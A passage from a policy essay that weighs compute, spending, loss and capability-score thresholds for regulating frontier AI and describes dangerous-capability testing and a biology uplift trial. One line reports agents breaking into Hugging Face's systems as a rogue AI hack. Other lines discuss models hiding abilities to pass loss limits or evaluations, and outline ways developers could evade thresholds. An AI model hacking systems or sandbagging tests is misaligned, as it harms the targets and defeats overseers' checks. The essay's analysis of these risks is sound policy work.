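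They defend it anyway, partly because a company knows the figure early, an outsider can check it, and a regulator can use it to rank all models. A developer might be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker, but cutting training compute usually produces a weaker model unless the developer has also found better methods. Knowing the figure early also lets the company put strong security in place for the training run itself, which matters because no later rule can recover weights that a thief has already copied.

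Training with more compute also costs more money. On the assumptions above, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $126 million, so no university department will cross that line by accident. This protects small developers only while compute stays expensive, and its price keeps falling.

Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties that depend on it should be. A crude number can justify requiring notification, tests and some precautions that the company may drop if the tests go well, but not a final verdict on the model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats a threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create, but smaller platforms aren't assumed to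 be safe.

Any fixed compute threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Brookings, an American think tank, reports concerns that California's law creates this incentive at 10²⁶ FLOP. The strength of the incentive depends on the duties that apply above the threshold. Few companies would accept a weaker model to avoid filling in a form, but some might to avoid months of outside testing. This is another reason to keep the duties light when a crude measure triggers them.

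### What the legal thresholds trigger

| Law | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and test results |
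| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports within 15 days; above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework and risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California, but with incident reports within 72 hours and registration for large developers |

In the EU, the compute threshold mostly determines who has the burden of proof. Under the AI Act, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which brings additional duties. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins. It can then argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the duties apply while officials consider the case. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless,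 because the Commission's view is that such a model still poses the risk and the safeguards only manage it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The threshold in EU law was still 10²⁵ on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, though the Commission has the power to change it. The news service MLex reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.

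The 2023 American order required less. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler expected companies to do it rather than report that they had not. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

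Its much lower threshold for biology had a weaker basis. Scaling laws are less well established for specialised biological tools than for language models, and data quality matters more. Heim and Koessler add that these tools need about a hundredth of the compute, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many laboratories.

California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. The law's text, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, so a big company can't avoid the revenue test by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that most of the duties apply only to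 developers that meet both tests. In October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models were above the compute threshold.

The revenue test spares small companies, but revenue is the wrong measure if the concern is what a model can do. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars but has no revenue would have only the lighter duties, however capable its model.

New York's rule is now nearly the same as California's. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set a compute-cost test of $100 million alongside the 10²⁶ operations. The original bill, on the New York State Senate's website, calculated that cost from average published American cloud prices at the start of training. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the amended version instead defines large developers by California's revenue test and cuts the maximum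 penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. Large developers must register by then, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that registration opened in November. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

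None of these laws bans training or releasing a model because of its size. New York's comes closest, because it bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. That statement mostly covers the company's ownership and contact details.

### What goes into the count

A threshold looks exact until somebody asks which operations count. Suppose that a developer spends the following amounts of compute on one model, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

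- 8.0 on pre-training;
- 1.0 on generating private practice problems, most of which it throws away;
- 1.5 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and the algorithm rewards good answers;
- 2.0 on experiments that fail;
- 0.3 on safety evaluations.

Suppose also that the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10 of these units.

| Counting rule | Total | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler recommend | 8.0 | No |
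| Original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as in California and New York | 9.5 | No, unless data generation counts too |
| All compute that contributes to capabilities, as in the European Commission's guidelines | 10.5 | Yes |
| Everything the developer spent | 12.8 | Yes |

Heim and Koessler give three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. Researchers derived the scaling laws from it. Fine-tuning usually adds only around 1 percent more, and the most they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model, was about 14 percent. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a rule that included fine-tuning would require them to recount each time. The 1 percent figure dates from 2024, before developers began to put much more compute into reinforcement learning for reasoning models, so it is probably too low now. If they keep increasing that compute, a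 company could stay under a pre-training threshold by moving work from pre-training to post-training. All the current laws in the table above count post-training, and I think the legislators were right to include it, even though it means more paperwork.

A small firm that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning another company's 10²⁶-operation model does not seem to count as a frontier developer under California's law, because the firm itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. Without that requirement, the law could cover the firm, since the law's compute total includes both the original training run and changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

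Under the EU's working rule, a company that modifies another's model takes on the provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 35 days on the same 10,000 chips. Hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, instead set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million.

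Both rules would miss changes that use little compute but greatly improve a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The number of FLOP a modifier uses is therefore a poor guide to how much capability it has added.

Distillation is the hardest case for counting compute. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent". Suppose the parent took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student takes 5 × 10²⁴. The European Commission doesn't count the parent's training compute towards the student's total, so the student falls below every general threshold in force. But a company may not be able to escape the rules by shrinking its own model, because the Commission's guidelines treat whatever a provider develops from a large pre-training run as the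 same model. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, this keeps smaller variants of a general-purpose model within the rules. A competitor that distils the same parent would apparently count only the compute used for its own student.

New York's original act addressed this by covering a distilled model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra. At the rental price used above, $5 million buys about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the general threshold. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website has no such rule, and neither does California's law. Counting all of the parent model's compute toward the distilled model would create other problems. A model small enough to run on a phone could be assigned 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company that trained its model on a competitor's outputs would have no way of knowing how much compute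 to count.

A compute threshold also needs a rule for synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. If a developer generates 100 private samples and keeps the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. It does not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, since nobody can reliably tell that data from the rest of the internet. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing synthetic data that took a lot of compute to generate, but most would hesitate because their competitors could then train on it too.

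Under the EU's rules, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a training run into pieces. A developer that trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year and adds 4 × 10²⁴ this year has crossed 10²⁵, even if it released the model in between. Similarly, if a developer averages the weights of three models trained separately with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵. The guidelines exclude compute used for evaluations, which is sensible, since a company should not get closer to a legal threshold by testing its model more thoroughly.

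### What two states would have to agree on

Two governments could both write "10²⁶ FLOP" into their laws and still cover different models. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, but they don't think the exact details are critical, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 30 percent equals a little over two months of growth. That is acceptable for a domestic filter, which would catch a few models early or late. It is a bigger problem in an agreement between rivals, because each will suspect the other of choosing the convenient method, and some of the differences are much larger than 30 percent. For the mixture-of-experts model above, counting total instead of active parameters changed the estimate by a factor of twenty.

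The EU's non-binding guidelines set out a general principle that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This can work in the EU because the Commission can interpret the principle and a court can overrule the Commission. States without a shared court would need an annex listing what counts, and a named body to update it. They would have to agree explicitly on how to treat post-training, private and public synthetic data, merged weights and distillation, and on who is responsible for a model that a company in one country trained and a company in another modified.

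An agreement would also have to define an operation. The AI Act refers to floating-point operations, while the American laws cover "integer or floating-point" operations. The difference would matter if developers moved to integer arithmetic. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. That rule is simple, but an inspector estimating the total from the number of chips and the hours they ran would still need to know the precision, because an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones.

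No estimate will be exact, so the text needs a rule for models close to the threshold. The Commission accepts a margin of 30 percent, so a company could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵. After the decade of argument over seismic readings, it would be unwise to leave this rule for later. The simplest solution might be to require notice somewhat below the threshold, say at 7 × 10²⁴ for a limit of 10²⁵, so that small estimation errors don't lead to accusations.

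The models a rule covers also depend on when it takes effect and which uses it includes. California's definition applies once a developer has begun training, and the state requires large developers to report on risks from models they use only internally. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market. An agreement that copied the European wording could miss a model that a government or company built for its own use and never sold, which may be the kind that other states worry about most.

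California has set reasonable criteria for revising its definitions: developers should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the answer should be simple to work out, and outsiders should be able to check it. A compute threshold with an agreed annex could meet all three. California's revenue test would not work in a treaty, because a state laboratory has no revenue.

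## Why a fixed compute number goes out of date, and what could replace it

Even if every government counted operations the same way, a given number of operations could train a more capable model each year. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, for instance with cleaner training text or better-designed networks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, rises about sixfold a year.

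If that rate holds, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take a sixth as much next year and a thirty-sixth the year after. The table below shows this decline over three years, using the earlier assumptions that an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its top speed.

| Years later | FLOP needed | Rental cost | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $126 million | 8 years |
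| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $21 million | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $3.5 million | 81 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $580,000 | 14 days |

The training compute needed for the capability drops below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months. The last column is the worrying one for an international agreement, because inspectors have a decent chance of noticing a training run that occupies thousands of chips for most of a year. A run that needs 1,000 chips for twelve weeks would be harder to notice, since it could fit into one corner of an ordinary data centre.

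The sixfold rate is uncertain, though. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take more than three and a half years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations.

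That rate is probably too slow for frontier models. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁶, and some improvements pay off only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a new design might save a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and three quarters at 10²⁵. Nobody outside the large companies can measure the rate at frontier scale.

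### More models above the threshold, more capability below it

Developers are also using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the total compute used for AI worldwide would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in earlier years.

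Estimates for April 2025 put about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. The median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10²⁵ (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (range 45 to 148), so the uncertainty is wide.

It is too early to check the forecast for 2028, and checking it will be hard even then, because companies seldom publish their training compute and the counts depend on outsiders' estimates. MLex reported that tens of models would soon exceed the EU threshold, which is consistent with the forecast but vague enough to fit many others. The best new evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and it suggests that the counts may be too high.

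Even if more models exceed a fixed compute threshold, more efficient training lets equally capable models fall below it. The threshold then increasingly singles out developers who used more compute than they needed. Suppose one model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025 and an equally capable one took 2 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Both could do the same harm, but only the older one exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California and New York have chosen.

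### Anthropic's disclosure and California's review

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. This matters for Kumar and Manning's forecast, which starts from such estimates.

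*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. California's law, SB 53, may still cover Anthropic, because training one model above 10²⁶ is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and a commenter under the same post points out that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed that threshold. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for each new *frontier model*, so a Claude model below the threshold could advance the state of the art without one.

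backslashN worries more about international plans. Some of them would let researchers publish new algorithms freely on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If a leading model needs less than 10²⁶ operations, clusters that nobody watches could become dangerous sooner than those plans assume. This is a short comment by an anonymous writer who hopes to have misunderstood, but the arithmetic in the table points the same way.

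California had already begun to rethink its AI safety law, SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to state officials, the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. On 18 November the state published a review of its AI safety rules, which its Government Operations Agency had prepared with outside experts.

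Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, not just developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. They could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. As the governor's office describes them, these measures depend on what companies and their models do, so a company could not avoid them by training its models with less compute.

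### What training compute leaves out

Regulators could change the number to keep up with rising efficiency, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that efficiency is not the only difficulty. Its analysis, written with a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, identifies three problems with rules based on compute.

**Some uses of compute add much more capability than others.** OpenAI probably made o1 by giving its earlier model GPT-4o extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI guesses that this training took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. o1, which also reasons for longer before answering, scored 77 percent on a set of hard science questions and 95 percent on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 48 and 50 percent for GPT-4o. If OpenAI had used the same training compute for more pre-training instead, the scores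 would hardly have changed.

**Developers use compute that the usual total omits.** Distillation and synthetic data raise the accounting questions described earlier. Developers also build reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and use AI to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. A FLOP total for the finished model may include none of this compute.

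**A model's abilities also depend on the tools and information it can access.** Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to a programmer's files and tools. With these, the model can do much more than it could alone, without any further training.

EU law lets officials consider evidence other than the 10²⁵ threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, still expected the threshold to decide most cases, because officials can't evaluate every general-purpose model.

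Caputo was writing when the returns from more pre-training seemed to be diminishing. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 largely support that view for the period up to late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, but doubts it. A rule aimed at pre-training would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress for nearly three years and caught much more of it in the fourth year, and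 its drafters could not have known this in advance.

### A lower threshold, or a moving one

The simplest fix is for everyone to adopt 10²⁵. Outsiders could check it by the same methods as 10²⁶, and companies in Europe already have to use it. It would also cover more of the 2026 Claude models, though we can't tell how many from Kaplan's statement that many used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

At the sixfold rate, the lower threshold would take 15 months longer to go out of date. On Kumar and Manning's median projections, it would also cover roughly twice as many models by 2028. It would apply to developers who spend about $13 million on a training run, down from $126 million. As with the higher threshold, a company could avoid it by using slightly less compute than the limit.

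Regulators could revise the number on a schedule, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on their goal. They would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow if they want to keep the number of regulated models steady, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to keep covering the same capability.

Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that rises with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify through 2028, which a small agency could handle. But applying the threshold requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers keep secret. A single very large run would also raise the threshold for every other developer. If one company trained a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would jump to 3 × 10²⁶, and most of the 2026 Claude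 models would be far below it despite being no safer than before.

Lowering the threshold each year has the opposite drawback. Dividing 10²⁶ by six every year gives 4.6 × 10²³ after three years, and more than 200 models already exceed 10²³. Regulators would also have to choose the rate. Dividing by Patel and Han's 1.9 each year instead of Ho and colleagues' 6 would leave the threshold more than thirty times higher after three years. Epoch AI doubts that any schedule would be enough, because the inputs to training keep changing along with its efficiency.

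Caputo reads the AI Act as requiring the European Commission to keep its criteria up to date with the technology, yet the compute threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2026. An international body that needs its members' consent would probably update a threshold more slowly. The parties might do better to agree that the threshold will change automatically each year unless they vote to stop it, so that a deadlock would not prevent updates.

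### Counting a developer's spending

A rule can also cover companies instead of models. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill of this kind, SB 27, on 7 December 2026. The bill's strictest duties fall on a "very large frontier developer", a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

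From April 2027, such a company could devote only a certain share of its compute to frontier research and development, and it would have to wait a certain period before using a new model to automate that work. The bill leaves both numbers blank for now. These are pacing measures, meaning they deliberately delay the arrival of more capable models.

A spending threshold should go out of date more slowly than a training compute threshold. A company that learns to train a model with a sixth of the compute is likely to put the savings into more experiments or a bigger model, leaving its budget unchanged. Auditors can check spending from payrolls and invoices. Unlike California's existing revenue test, a spending test would also cover a start-up with no sales.

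Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors. Their main criticism, in *Analyzing SB 27*, is that both of the bill's pacing measures exempt models under 10²⁵ FLOP. They think a new model below that size can probably already beat the larger, several-month-old models that a company would be allowed to use during the waiting period. If so, the company could do its research with small new models instead.

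The spending test has a similar gap, because it counts only money that goes into models above 10²⁵. A measure that should have aged well therefore depends on one that is ageing badly. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, and they list other ways around the bill:

- Start-ups could do the research with a large company's models, and the results could find their way back to it.
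- Each developer may choose how to measure its operations, so a company with several kinds of chips could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.
- Independent verification of the companies' compute reports would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect.

Better records would help with the last two. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours, user and purpose of every workload and let auditors examine the log. They concede that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but argue that additional safeguards would let auditors keep the error to about 6 percent even if the company tried to mislead them.

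SB 27 may never take effect, because a draft federal law would override state laws on AI model development for three years (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). A spending test in a treaty would have further problems. A billion dollars buys more engineers in some countries than in others, and a government can hide a military laboratory's budget more easily than a company can hide its accounts from its investors. Spending is also a poor guide to who already has a dangerous model, even if it helps identify who is likely to build the next one. A small group that spent $3.5 million to reproduce a frontier model from two years earlier would be far below the threshold.

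### Scoring the model

If capability is what matters, regulators could try to measure it directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses a statistical method from educational testing to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare two models even if they were not run on all the same benchmarks.

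A score of this kind reflects progress from any source, including reasoning training, which a FLOP count misses. But the score is less precise than it looks. In data accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If an agreement set a threshold at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether that model was above it. Given the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, negotiators should expect this uncertainty to cause trouble.

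The choice of benchmarks matters too. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which draws mostly on private tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to notes on the index titled *Epoch AI*. Outsiders could check a score only if they had access to the model and a common set of tests. A company that wanted a low score could test the model at low effort or without tools. The score also arrives after training, too late to help decide how well to guard the weights during the run.

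### Limits on loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare their models by pre-training loss, the average prediction error that scaling laws describe. Developers can follow this measure during training, and Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a start.

After reading a stretch of text, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were guessing between two equally likely tokens.

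Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what those capabilities will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

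A limit based on loss is attractive because loss falls whether a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently. A model that reaches a loss of 0.70 with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would meet the same limit as one that needed 10²⁶ FLOP, so a sixfold gain in efficiency would not make the limit obsolete.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the objections. The first is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. The second is that developers can shift it by changing how they train or how they format the test. The third is that a cap on loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

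Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's capability index, supports the point about reinforcement learning:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, whose index score is 12 points higher. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

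Comparing companies is harder still, because OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on a sample of their own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If a word carries a total error of 2, a model that reads it as one token has a loss of 2, while a model that reads it as two tokens averages 1. A common limit on loss per token would therefore bind Anthropic first. This problem looks fixable, since testers could divide by characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also expect that a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set.

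Cheating is a harder problem. To stay within a loss limit, a company only has to make its model look worse than it is, which is easy, whereas cheating on most tests means making a model look better. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives some real text a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler versions unless they could read the training code, inspect the data and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, which takes far more access than counting chips.

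Larsen and colleagues also warn about an overhang, a store of improvements that companies discover but are not allowed to use. If someone steals these improvements, or a company abandons the limit, progress could jump. They still favour the proposal as a starting point that its proposers could amend, because a delay is useful even if some catching up follows. They accept that loss doesn't measure progress outside pre-training, a weakness Pachocki acknowledges in his own post, and think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

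Kaplan's claim that a cap on loss would push companies towards more dangerous methods goes further than saying that loss is an incomplete measure. Nobody has tested this prediction, and it applies mainly to a cap. If reaching a certain loss only required a company to notify a regulator and arrange tests, the company would have much less reason to reorganise its training to avoid it. The regulator would still need to ask for new tests after major post-training, because GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but scored 15.5 points apart.

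### Whether compute should stay

Someone could argue for dropping compute as a trigger by pointing to 2026, when Anthropic advanced the frontier with models below the American threshold. A threshold low enough to include such models for several years would soon include hundreds of ordinary ones. Meanwhile, officials and the public might assume that any model below the threshold had been judged safe, even though nobody had examined it. On this view, a legislature should regulate frontier companies as companies or test models for dangerous abilities, depending on which it is concerned about.

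The main reasons to keep a compute threshold are timing and access. Compute can be estimated before a model is trained and without the company's internal figures, whereas an index score requires a finished model and a loss figure has to come from the company. Despite the three problems it describes, Epoch AI concludes that compute can help identify which models deserve scrutiny, and it expects the most capable models to keep coming from the largest budgets. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

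These positions are closer than they sound. There is strong evidence against using 10²⁶, or any other fixed number, as the only test of which models matter. The evidence is much weaker against requiring developers to give notice of large training runs, since this places little burden on them and runs of that size are worth knowing about in any case.

How an agreement combines its triggers may matter more than which ones it includes. SB 27 joins its two tests with "and", so a company that doesn't meet both is exempt. The EU joins its compute threshold and the Commission's power to designate models with "or", so the Commission can still cover a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities are equivalent. With "or", a developer avoids the rule only by staying under every threshold, so an efficient company that avoids the compute test may still meet the spending test. Joining tests with "or" also brings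 in more models and companies that are harmless, which is tolerable only if the first duty is light, such as notifying a regulator and submitting the model for testing.

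## Dangerous-capability evaluations and what they can settle

A developer can easily submit a large model for testing, but it is harder to decide what the testers should look for and what must happen if they find it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes the broadly similar approach that large AI companies take. They start from a harm they fear and work towards something they can measure.

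### From a feared harm to a duty

An invented cyberattack can illustrate the steps:

1. Security experts write a threat scenario, which describes who would do the harm and how. In this one, a criminal gang with ordinary programming skills shuts down the pumps of a regional water company.
2. The experts ask what prevents this today. They conclude that such gangs can get into a company's office computers but cannot find unknown weaknesses in the software that runs the pumps. The capability to test for is therefore finding those weaknesses.
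3. Testers build a copy of a water company's network and plant 20 unpublished weaknesses in it.
4. They try to bring out the best performance the model is capable of, which evaluators call elicitation. They give it the tools that a gang could get, let it try many times, and use a version that doesn't refuse to help.
5. They count the weaknesses it finds, say 12 of the 20.
6. They compare the score with a capability threshold that somebody fixed before the test, say 10 of the 20.
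7. The developer does what the rule requires of a model above the threshold, such as offering its full abilities only to customers whose identity the company has checked.

Dangerous-capability evaluations rely on expert judgment as well as measurement. If the experts are wrong about what holds gangs back, even a perfectly run test will measure the wrong ability. Companies also tend to express their capability thresholds in words. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two honest developers could translate that phrase into quite different test scores, so a treaty that copied it would still need to specify a score.

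The easiest assessment to run compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it probably adds no biological risk. This comparison rarely helps with a frontier model, which usually scores higher than its predecessors. A bottleneck assessment tests the model for one ability that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory skill. A threat simulation is an uplift study that measures how much the model helps people complete a harmless version of much of an attack. It doesn't depend on experts having picked the right bottleneck, but it takes much longer.

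### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Nobody knew whether the models would also help a beginner do laboratory work.

The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus. It randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use both the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers off. The internet-only group matters as a baseline because novices can learn a lot from search engines and YouTube.

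*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the whole workflow with AI, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) without it. Completing the workflow was the study's main measure, registered in advance. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four (P = 0.759).

This was research, so no legal duty depended on the outcome. If developers had faced a duty triggered by a doubling of the novices' success rate, as in the imaginary Larch treaty, at least 11 of the 77 people with AI would have needed to finish to trigger it. Only 4 did, so the developers would have had no such duty.

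However, the trial was too small to rule out a doubling. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio of about 0.2 to 2.8. If the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from such a low starting rate, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group.

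Whether the duty applied would therefore depend on who had the burden of proof. The evidence would fall far short if a regulator had to show that the models doubled the success rate, but developers would also lack the evidence to show that they did not.

The smaller measures point towards some benefit from AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of the 17. If the measures were independent coin tosses, a result this one-sided would happen about once in 7,000 tries, but they are far from independent because the same people produced all of them.

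*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer and found a very different result. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If a rule set the trigger at a doubling, that result would impose the duty even at the low end of the interval. The two studies are compatible, since knowing what to do is different from being able to do it by hand. But negotiators who wrote "doubles the success of novices" without naming the task would have left the main question open.

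The laboratory trial was also slow. It ended in August 2025, and discussion of its results began in February 2026, when Anthropic was already releasing Claude Opus 4.6. A company is unlikely to delay every new model that long, so regulators would probably have to rely on quicker tests and use trials like this one to check whether those tests predict anything.

### What the main kinds of test have found

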